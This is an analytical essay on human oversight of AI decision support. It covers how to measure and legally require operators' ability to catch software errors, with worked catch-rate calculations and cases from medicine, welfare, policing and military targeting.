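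The law can set a precise limit on something that varies by degree. A driver doing 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one doing 49, but legislators can still set the speed limit at 50, and police can enforce it because speed is easy to measure. A legal minimum for retained capacity could work the same way if someone could measure that capacity.

Retained capacity is much harder to measure than speed, so drink-driving limits may be a better comparison than speed limits. Their purpose is to stop people from driving when they can't do so safely, but the police test for alcohol, which is easy to measure and predicts unsafe driving imperfectly. An organisation could similarly require operators to catch a minimum share of planted errors. However, operators might learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones, a problem drink-driving laws don't have.

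A graded scale can also include a fixed minimum. *Automation*, a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, requires that users have an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks" at every level of automation, partly because people who are less involved may eventually lose knowledge and skills. However, an inspector would have trouble proving that a task was not meaningful.

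### If-then rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, took a middle position. They use Sharkey's five levels with slight changes, but let the context decide which level is enough. Each rule has the form "if the weapon is used in this way, then people must have at least this much control". The "if" part covers what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. In the version they later developed, the main rules are roughly these:

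| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, in predictable surroundings | A person supervises and can override it (level 4) |
| People chose the target during planning | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed (level 3) |
| The area contains no civilians, as on the high seas | A person approves each target (level 3) |
| States have not agreed on an exception | A person selects the target, alone or from alternatives (level 1 or 2) |

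Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning or searching an area for hours, are reasons for using the stricter levels. Level 5 is ruled out unless the limits on time and place are so tight that a human is really choosing the target.

Sharkey rejects levels 3 and 4 everywhere, which would seem to prohibit defences such as Iron Dome, Israel's shield against rockets, when they fire under human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini can allow such defences without allowing the same level of control for attacks on a city. Their default also partly addresses the worry about erosion. A military that wants less control than level 2 has to propose an exception and get other states to agree, so it cannot drop below that level through a series of unannounced cuts. However, a harmless new use also has to wait for an agreement that may take years.

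The rules were written for weapons and don't transfer directly to decision support. Software that only gives advice satisfies level 2 or 3 by design, so the default would permit a hurried choice from a list as well as a careful one. Instead of using the levels, Amoroso and colleagues' 2026 work on decision support relies on interfaces that allow for human limits, a clear division of responsibility, and training that encourages scepticism about the software.

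The "if" part could still be useful if the "then" part named what the operator must be able to do. For example, if software recommends doses from records that often have gaps, then the prescriber must be able to question the patient and must know which conditions change the dose. At the child-protection agency, new reports come with files that nobody has checked, so the rule would require a caseworker who can find out about the family independently. These cases would go to Ruth. Daniel could review the scores for families whose files several colleagues had already corrected.

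## What laws and military policies require of the operator

No law yet assigns cases to operators according to what each can find out. Legislators have mostly either required a competent person to oversee the software or restricted decisions that the software makes alone. Neither approach specifies how much the person must be able to do without the system, though a few rules come close.

### The EU's AI Act

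The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties. It regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and migration authorities use to make decisions about people. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act covers decision support because a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. However, it exempts some systems that don't materially influence the outcome, and it doesn't apply to purely military systems.

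The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
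- stop the system

The list in Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to store knowledge of the system's limitations, retrieve it when something looks odd, and manipulate information to interpret the output. Nothing on the list requires them to be able to acquire information about the case from outside the system. The knowledge it covers is about the software rather than patients, families or job applicants. Daniel, the expert on the risk score, closely fits this description of an overseer. Ruth fits it poorly, although she catches far more errors than he does when most of them come from bad information.

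The European Commission's *Article 26* leaves more room for Ruth because it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence could include knowing the local families, and support could include time to telephone a school. But the article doesn't specify what the person must be competent at, so a deployer could also take it to mean knowing the software. A separate clause requires deployers who control the input data to ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative", but a set of files can meet that standard even if a clerk has merged two families in one of them.

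The duty to be aware of automation bias is weak because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even the trained physicians. A deployer could prove its staff's awareness with a training certificate without knowing how often they catch errors.

Proof of competence is often weaker than that. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why better proof is hard to get. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments with real overseers are expensive and have to be repeated in each setting.

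The logs that deployers must keep for at least six months are not enough to establish how often operators catch the system's errors either. A lender's log might show how often staff overruled the software, and the lender will eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay, but it will never learn which refused applicants would have repaid. To measure how often staff catch wrongful refusals, the lender would have to insert fictional applications that the software wrongly rejects and count how many the staff approve. Neither article requires such a test.

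These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation covers. The Act's general application date had been 2 August 2026.

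### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software picks people out from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The second person adds less if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 70% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones, and either can block a match. If their errors are independent, together they catch 91% of the false matches and reject nearly 10% of the true ones. If they always mistake the same lookalikes for true matches, they still catch only 70%. Requiring them to check "separately" should stop one from copying the other, but they may still make the same mistake if both are looking at the same blurred picture.

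In January 2020, police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched an old driving licence photograph of Williams with an image from the shop's security video. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but the contractor had only watched the same video and had not witnessed the theft, so this apparent confirmation added little to the software's match.

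Williams sued, and the 2024 settlement contains one of the clearest requirements that people gather information independently. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match or a photo line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold such a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. Compliance is fairly easy to check because a reviewer can look for that evidence in the case file. However, an officer who already believes the match may still accept weak evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect somewhere in the same district.

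The EU's two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate there under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to detention. Article 26 does prohibit police from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely on" a match in recorded footage, but the strength of that protection depends heavily on how "solely" is interpreted.

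### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also uses the word "solely". It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Read literally, the article requires none of the four operations, because a decision is no longer solely automated once a clerk clicks "approve".

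European data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2018 guidelines. They require meaningful oversight by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data. This requirement covers manipulating and, to some extent, acquiring, though all the relevant data might come from the software's own file. Courts have also looked at what reviewers do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had used automated decisions to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud, because the company had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in them.

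The EU Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA*, also in 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision, which is how sellers of decision support usually describe their products. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

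The judgment is important for decision support because it considers the effect of the advice, not just the operator's formal freedom. But it gives no test for "strongly", and the obvious test, how often lenders follow the score, is a poor one because it can't distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones. The judgment also doesn't directly require any of the operations, but a lender that wants to show it does not draw strongly on the score would benefit from producing cases in which staff lent to people with poor scores because of something the agency had not seen, such as a new employment contract.

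Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act names none of the four operations, so an organisation can't tell from its wording whether a reviewer has to consult anything beyond what the screen shows. The Act also permits fully automated decisions in more cases than the GDPR does, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. An organisation with accurate software therefore has less reason to employ a reviewer who does nothing useful, but the person who hears a complaint still has to be able to understand it.

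California comes closest to specifying what the operator must do. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover significant decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The rules do not apply to a business if a person is involved in the decision. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse the output "and any other information that is relevant", and have the authority to change the decision.

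This wording requires storing and manipulating information, and at least suggests acquiring it. It doesn't require retrieving it, so a reviewer who knows the software's faults but never recalls them under pressure would qualify. A business could show compliance by testing the reviewer's knowledge, recording which other documents the reviewer opened, and giving examples of changed decisions. The requirement to review "other information" is weak because a recruiter can meet it by reading the same CV that the software scored, but would need to call a former employer to catch a false entry in it.

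Under the GDPR and its British and Californian counterparts, human involvement exempts an organisation from duties such as explaining an automated decision or letting people opt out of it. This gives organisations an incentive to claim that their reviewers are involved, while saving money by keeping that involvement slight. The people affected may then lose a legal protection even though the review catches almost no errors.

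### Verification under the law of war

Military operators fall outside the AI Act but are still subject to the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. This duty binds them whatever tools they use, so it applies when they use decision support, although the article does not mention it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

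Verifying a target means acquiring information, and the software's own confidence score hardly counts as a check on the software. The difficulty is deciding how much verification is "feasible". When a missile is on its way, there may be time to check almost nothing. Lack of time is harder to accept as a reason from an army that ran short because it chose to attack a thousand targets in a day. If that excuse were allowed, an army could reduce its duty to verify by working faster. For a fixed building such as the school at Minab, getting a recent satellite image would normally be feasible.

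### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy. Designers must enable a weapon's users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military services must certify that operators have been trained to do so, and must review the training periodically so that operators understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government white paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term and rejected any fixed level for all cases. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to deliberate than staff in a planning office. But the directive gives no method for finding the appropriate level, so an officer who believes that 20 seconds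 is too short cannot cite a minimum.

The directive does not cover most decision support, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It does cover the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon that point out potential targets to the operator or rank those already selected. If a separate program at headquarters proposes the same target, the directive apparently does not apply, although the operator has to do the same reasoning in both cases. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the software-driven chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition.

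The directive's wording may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. The memorandum also orders a curriculum to teach national security staff about AI's capabilities and limitations. Like Article 14, this requirement concerns knowledge of the software, which would not by itself preserve anyone's ability to assess a target without the software.

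A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive's guidelines to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He also pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. If software takes over most of their work, the remaining operator has to make up for the lost checks. Bill Bender, a retired general, supports legislative oversight but worries that restrictions will not loosen quickly enough as the software improves.

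The Senate committee's version is more specific. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Such records could provide the list of strikes involving software that Airwars could not get from Central Command. The bill would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". This is the only provision discussed here that calls for measuring retained capacity. Measuring it would need money, but the Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which would oversee the testing of autonomous weapons. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI.

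### British policy and the digital targeting web

A 2022 British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists this as one of three phrases that Australia's partners use for the same underlying law. "Involvement" is, if anything, weaker than the American "judgment", because a person can be involved in a decision without exercising judgment.

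A later British policy, JSP 936 of 2024, covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to software that only gives advice. One principle is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs". This helps, but officers can understand what an output means and how the software produced it and still be unable to tell that it is false.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that forces can strike sooner after detecting a target. Faster transmission could give officers more time to think, if commanders let them use the time saved that way. But commanders could also use all of it to strike more targets, because neither policy sets a minimum time for review or requires a source outside the web.

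### Geneva, and what Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

The international text that deals most directly with advice from AI is a political declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Under the declaration, personnel should be trained well enough to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, to make "context-informed judgments" about using it and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding and has no procedure for checking whether states follow it.

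The negotiations in Geneva are narrower, covering only autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 states agreed to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be binding. Reuters reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) described the effort as having run aground. The negotiators' working drafts describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening in those tasks. Software that leaves the decision to a person would fall outside this description, unless states decide that approving everything does not count as intervening.

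The United States and China may have reached a wider agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to this. The agreement would cover decision support, but no written statement from the talks included it. Even if both governments confirmed it, an officer who signed off after 20 seconds would comply with the agreement as Bessent described it.

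| Text | Reaches decision support? | Operations it demands | Operations it omits | Possible evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, through the person who decides | Acquiring, manipulating | Storing, retrieving | Source and date of each fact in the target file |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon | Storing, manipulating | Acquiring, retrieving | Training certificates, tests with operators |
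| JSP 936 | Yes | Storing, manipulating | Acquiring, retrieving | Tests of users' understanding |
| 2023 declaration | Yes | Storing, manipulating | Acquiring, retrieving | Exercises with planted errors |
| Geneva negotiations | Probably not | None yet | All four | None until there is a text |
| Reported US-China understanding | Yes | None | All four | None until there is a text |

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

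All these texts are based on the assumption that a person can improve on the software or at least restrain it. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that such policies may do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a human will supposedly catch its errors. When an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the human, so the policies give legal backing to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

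A Wisconsin case shows how human discretion can serve as a justification for using a score that the human cannot check. A judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, before sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. The company kept its method secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could check the calculation for errors. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because judges retained discretion over the sentence. The court required that the score not determine the sentence and that the report containing it carry written warnings.

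Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

One reply is that people are more capable overseers than Green suggests. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study caught most of the AI's errors on the clearest findings, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had payment and feedback. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers can be effective if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and intentions that fit the role. In many of the failures Green describes, the overseers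 lacked one of these, usually access to the facts. This answers the claim that oversight can't work, but it doesn't address the complaint that the law rarely checks whether oversight is working.

The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so a company that assigns an untrained overseer breaches Article 26 whether or not the overseer makes a mistake. That should make it harder to blame the overseer. But the same article requires the overseer to have authority, and an employer can later cite that authority as proof that the overseer was free to decide otherwise. Overseers would be better protected from blame if employers also had to record how much time and which sources each overseer had.

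Green's proposal has drawbacks. Approval in advance applies to a whole class of cases, like the limits that Wood's commander sets before launch, so it can't reveal that one database entry is out of date. Experiments also cost money that a small agency may lack, and requiring them could delay software that would make fewer mistakes than the agency's staff do. An agency could reduce the cost by relying on another agency's results, but only if its own caseworkers have similar skills and sources. If the experiment tested people like Ruth and the agency employs people like Daniel, the results could be badly wrong for that agency.

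## How to set a sufficient threshold for a given use

An agency that followed Green's advice and tested its reviewers before adopting an algorithm would first have to decide what result counts as good enough. Existing laws and policies give it little help, because they call for competence or judgment without specifying how much. The missing amount is the threshold, the least retained capacity that is sufficient for a given use. An organisation can work it out in six steps:

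1. State what the control is for. This is a value judgment.
2. Estimate how often the system is wrong, what causes its errors and what happens after each kind. This is empirical, but how bad the consequences are is a value judgment.
3. Decide how many wrong approvals are tolerable. This is a value judgment.
4. Calculate the catch rate that keeps wrong approvals within that number. This is arithmetic.
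5. Find out what sources, knowledge, reasoning time and practice operators need to reach that catch rate. This is empirical.
6. Add up the false rejections and the working hours, and decide whether the review is worth them. The adding up is empirical and the decision is a value judgment.

It helps to separate value judgments from calculations, because a value judgment is easy to overlook once it is built into one. For example, an engineer who reports that operators must catch 90% of errors is relying on someone's decision about how many errors people should have to tolerate.

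### What the control is for

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, but accept that others might put accuracy, trust or accountability first. The choice of purpose affects what operators need. In a study of people overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The study concludes that overseers who are meant to prevent ethical harm need good access to the facts and a real influence on the outcome, and that both may matter less when the purpose is performance. This seems right for someone who only keeps a good system running, but a reviewer who is meant to improve performance by catching errors needs the facts as much as an overseer preventing ethical harm does.

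A catch rate covers only the purposes that an organisation can measure by counting errors. If the organisation also wants to hold the operator morally responsible, then on Sterz and colleagues' account the operator must be able to affect the outcome, know enough about the situation and be in control of their own actions. A physician who signs off on the recommendations of nearly perfect software without understanding the cases does not know enough, even if the software makes so few errors that nobody needs to catch them.

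### The required catch rate

If a system makes N recommendations and a share e of them are wrong, there are N × e wrong recommendations. An operator with catch rate c approves N × e × (1 − c) of these. To keep wrong approvals to at most T, the operator needs:

c ≥ 1 − T ÷ (N × e)

In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the organisation tolerates ten wrong approvals. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, the operator must catch at least 90 of the 100 errors, a catch rate of 90%. If 1% are wrong, the catch rate can be zero, because the system makes only ten errors.

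The reviewer with other sources, who catches 70%, would let 30 errors through at the 10% error rate and is good enough only if the system is wrong no more than about 3.3% of the time. The organisation could train the reviewer, buy better software, use the software for fewer cases or decide to tolerate 30 errors. It should fix T before it tests anybody, because once the results are in it will be tempted to tolerate the extra errors and set the threshold to match what its current staff can do.

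Even when the required catch rate is zero, somebody has to check that the system is still wrong only 1% of the time. That takes people who can recognise its errors, though far fewer than reviewing every case would.

An operator who rejects every recommendation has a catch rate of 100%, so the threshold also needs an upper limit on false rejections. If at most R false rejections are tolerable, the false rejection rate can be no higher than R ÷ (N × (1 − e)), where N × (1 − e) is the number of correct recommendations. With 900 correct recommendations and 45 tolerable false rejections, the limit is 5%.

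The threshold should also account for the time reviews take. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong and the operator catches 90% of those, each error caught takes between five and six hours. If only 2% are wrong, the required catch rate is 50%, and the same 500 hours catch ten errors at 50 hours each. Fifty hours is easily justified if the error would have killed someone, but far too long if it would have delayed a parcel. Reviewing also takes time from other work, such as a physician's time with patients.

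### Where the formula fails

When the error rate is low, small differences in it greatly change the result. An organisation that believes its system is wrong 1% of the time will conclude that operators need not catch any errors. If the true rate is 2%, they need to catch half the errors, and if it is 5%, they need to catch 80%. Small tests can't measure the rate this precisely. A system that makes no errors in 300 test cases could still be wrong about 1% of the time, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Tests in which experts label the system's own inputs also miss shared-input errors, so the true rate is probably higher than the measured one. A cautious organisation would put the highest plausible rate into the formula and recalculate whenever it updates the software or moves it somewhere new.

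The formula also uses averages. An operator who catches exactly 90% of errors lets through an average of ten per batch of 1,000, but by chance the number will exceed ten in about four batches out of ten. To be 95% sure of letting through no more than ten in a given batch, the operator needs a catch rate of about 94%.

Even that figure assumes that errors occur independently. One broken data feed may produce 100 wrong recommendations in an afternoon, and an operator who misses the first will probably miss the rest. If operators notice nine such faults in ten, their average catch rate is 90%, but the fault they miss leads to 100 wrong approvals, ten times the tolerable number. Raising the catch rate enough to prevent this would take a lot of effort. It may be easier to limit how many recommendations of one kind anyone can approve before somebody checks how the first few turned out.

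The method works even less well when the harm would be catastrophic. Suppose a missile-warning system will raise one false alarm in the next 27 years, and a government accepts at most a one in 1,000 chance that its leaders act on it. The duty officers then need a catch rate of 99.9%. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, they would have to recognise about 3,000 simulated false alarms in a row without a mistake. Even then, nobody could honestly certify that they had met the threshold, because no simulation reproduces the fear Petrov felt. The government would do better to ensure that no single approval can cause the catastrophe, for example by requiring confirmation from a different type of sensor.

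Sorting uses by risk, as Liu and Xu (2025) do in *Human-controllable AI*, avoids the numbers altogether. In their scheme, AI may decide alone in low-risk work such as data entry, and it may propose decisions under human supervision in moderate-risk work such as content moderation. In high-risk work such as surgery, it may only support a person who decides. An organisation can apply tiers like these before anyone knows the error rate, and a full calculation would be wasted effort for trivial uses. But the top tier guarantees only that a person makes the final decision, as the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name did.

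### What operators need to reach the catch rate

The same catch rate can require very different capacities, depending on what causes the errors. If the target is 90% and bad information causes 80 of every 100 errors, an operator who catches every processing error still needs outside sources that expose at least 70 of those 80. If bad information causes only 20, the sources need to expose at least ten.

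Getting the fact is just the first step. If catching an information error takes all four operations, and success at each is independent of the others, the operator has to succeed at each about 97% of the time to catch 70 errors out of 80. Few people are that reliable late in a shift, so there is good reason to change the procedure as well as the person. For example, if the software showed the date of every picture next to the recommendation, reviewers would not have to remember to ask for it.

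Operators who have the right sources and knowledge may still fail to use them. Sterz and colleagues therefore include self-control and fitting intentions among their conditions for effective oversight. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars where nothing ever happens may be unable to stay attentive, even if they know the job well. A manager who has to fill a vacancy with the best candidate and also check the software for unfairness may not want to find any. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and at least one of them, accountability, can do both. People who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report after every override, they may let a bad recommendation through because they can't explain their doubts well enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the same conditions to job design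 and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy.

Time is easier to specify than motivation. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, builds on four years of work by a NATO research group. The group's framework has six dimensions: freedom to choose among the possible actions, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. The group turned these into sample requirements for engineers, with placeholders in brackets. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace each placeholder with something measurable and devise a test for it.

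A project could fill in that blank by giving operators wrong recommendations, with one, five or fifteen minutes to review each, and recording the shortest time at which they reach the required catch rate. It would have to repeat the test as conditions change. Boardman and McNeish expect such reassessment to be necessary, but difficult in the middle of an operation.

An organisation can also lower the catch rate it needs by setting tighter limits on how the system is used. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Jonathan Kwik, 2022) combines proposals about autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2021 into a single model with five elements: awareness, the choice of whether to use the weapon at all, control over the context in which it operates, predictability and accountability. The elements build on one another, so a commander who understands a weapon poorly can compensate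 with much tighter limits on where, when and against what it operates.

The formula gives the same result for decision support. If a commander uses the software only in terrain where it is wrong 2% of the time instead of 10%, the required catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, and it falls further with fewer recommendations. But the commander still has to know the terrain, as Wood's commander does, so ignorance of the software is easier to make up for than ignorance of the terrain.

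None of the three frameworks sets a threshold. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and take "effective" to mean effective enough for the context, but they leave others to decide how much is enough. Kwik ends by asking how much transparency and reconnaissance the law of war requires.

The frameworks also give too little weight to where the operator's knowledge comes from. In the NATO group's sample requirements, the system provides the information the operator uses to understand the situation, so an operator could meet the requirements while making a shared-input error. Kwik's model is better here because the commander learns about the area from reconnaissance rather than from the weapon. But a headquarters that uses decision support may receive its reconnaissance through the same software that proposes the targets.

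### Scans, benefit claims and military targets

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the procedure. In each case, a person reviews every recommendation of one kind.

| | Mammograms the software clears | Benefit claims it would refuse | Fixed buildings it proposes as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 9,450 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Wrong ones | 9 | 200 | 5 |
| Tolerable wrong approvals | 6 | 20 | 1 |
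| Required catch rate | 33% | 90% | 80% |
| Time per review | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total time | 315 hours | 1,000 hours | 200 hours |
| Wrong rejections at a 5% rate | 472 | 90 | 5 |

**Medical scans.** The purpose here is accuracy. The required catch rate looks easy to reach, but false rejections are the problem. At a false rejection rate of 5%, radiologists would call back 472 healthy women to find three more cancers. To call back only 50, they would need a rate of about 0.5%.

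They could instead read only the scans the software is least certain about. Suppose the 945 least certain scans include six of the nine missed cancers. If the radiologists catch half of those six, they still find three cancers, but they call back only about 47 healthy women and spend 32 hours instead of 315. A randomised Swedish trial with 80,000 women (Lång and colleagues, 2023) used software in a similar way, to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. This reduced the number of readings by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found.

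If the software misses a tumour that is visible on the scan, it has made a processing error, and the radiologist mainly needs skill at reading scans to catch it. Outside information matters less than in the other two cases, though earlier scans can help, and so can asking the woman whether she has felt a lump. The hospital should therefore put most of its effort into keeping radiologists in practice at reading scans that the software has not marked.

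Suppose the same software recommends paying another 8,000 benefit claims, and 160 of the recommendations are wrong. If the agency would tolerate 200 mistaken payments, its caseworkers do not need to review these claims, which saves 4,000 hours. The agency has decided that a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful payment, because someone who is refused may be unable to pay the rent. A finance ministry might disagree, and no experiment could show which of them is right.

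The 90% catch rate for refusals probably requires caseworkers to contact claimants. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, a computer took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Many had worked for only part of the year, so the scheme raised false debts against hundreds of thousands of people. A caseworker would have found the mistake by asking for payslips, but not by rechecking the arithmetic. The errors were also clustered, since they shared one cause. When errors are clustered, catching one can expose all the others if the agency acts on what its staff report.

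Appeals can correct some of the wrongful refusals that caseworkers miss, and they are an independent check because claimants know their own circumstances. If caseworkers catch 70% of the wrongful refusals, 60 remain, and if two thirds of those people appeal successfully, the number falls to the tolerable 20. But an agency that relies on appeals may leave people waiting months for their money, and people who are ill or can't read the letter well are less likely to appeal. The agency also has to make a value judgment about whether refusals it later reverses should count towards the 20.

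**Military targets.** A headquarters can use a tolerable number of wrongly bombed buildings only as a planning figure, to help decide how many analysts and which sources it needs. Many people will object to naming any such number, and they have a legal point. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each attack, so the number excuses no attack that a feasible check would have stopped. But a headquarters that refuses to choose a number, and uses software that is wrong 5% of the time, has in effect accepted whatever number results.

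If outdated information causes four of the five errors, reviewers who see only the target file will catch at most about one, or 20%. To catch 80%, they need a recent picture of every building and often another way to find out who is inside. If each review takes two hours, 20 analysts could review the 100 buildings in one ten-hour day. A headquarters that wants to strike 1,000 such targets in a day would need 200 analysts. If it has only 20, it has to strike fewer targets or accept a catch rate below the required 80%.

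The five false rejections matter less here because a fixed building will usually still be there tomorrow. A target that is firing at someone needs a separate calculation. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise reject a single level of control for all weapons and uses, and propose if-then rules instead. If part of the purpose of human control is to have a person consider each decision to kill, officers have to think about every target, even when the software is so accurate that the formula gives a catch rate of zero.

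### Measuring what operators can do

Planting errors is the most direct test, because it measures the operator's catch rate while the system is in use. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A hospital or an agency could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, as long as somebody withdraws them before anyone acts on them.

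The test needs many planted errors to measure a catch rate precisely. If an operator catches 18 out of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the operator catches 180 out of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. Few operators will see 200 planted errors in a year, so an organisation may be able to certify a team long before it can certify any one member.

A test of operators also can't include too many wrong recommendations. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images that resembled luggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A test in which half the recommendations are wrong will therefore make operators look better at catching errors than they are in normal work.

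Planted errors should also resemble real ones. A processing error is easy to fake because the tester only has to change the software's conclusion, but an information error is harder because a caseworker who telephones an invented family will get no answer. One solution is to use a real case whose file was once wrong, show the operator the old file, and arrange for the school or doctor to answer questions as they would have at the time.

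When an operator misses a planted error, a short conversation can reveal which step failed. The tester first asks what usually makes such a recommendation wrong. If the operator can't answer, they never learned the relevant rule. If they know the rule but didn't think of it during the review, they failed to recall it. If they thought of it but had no way to check the fact, they lacked a source. If they had both the rule and the fact and still approved the recommendation, either their reasoning failed or they had too little time for it. This is more useful than a score because more software training won't help an operator who has no way to check the fact.

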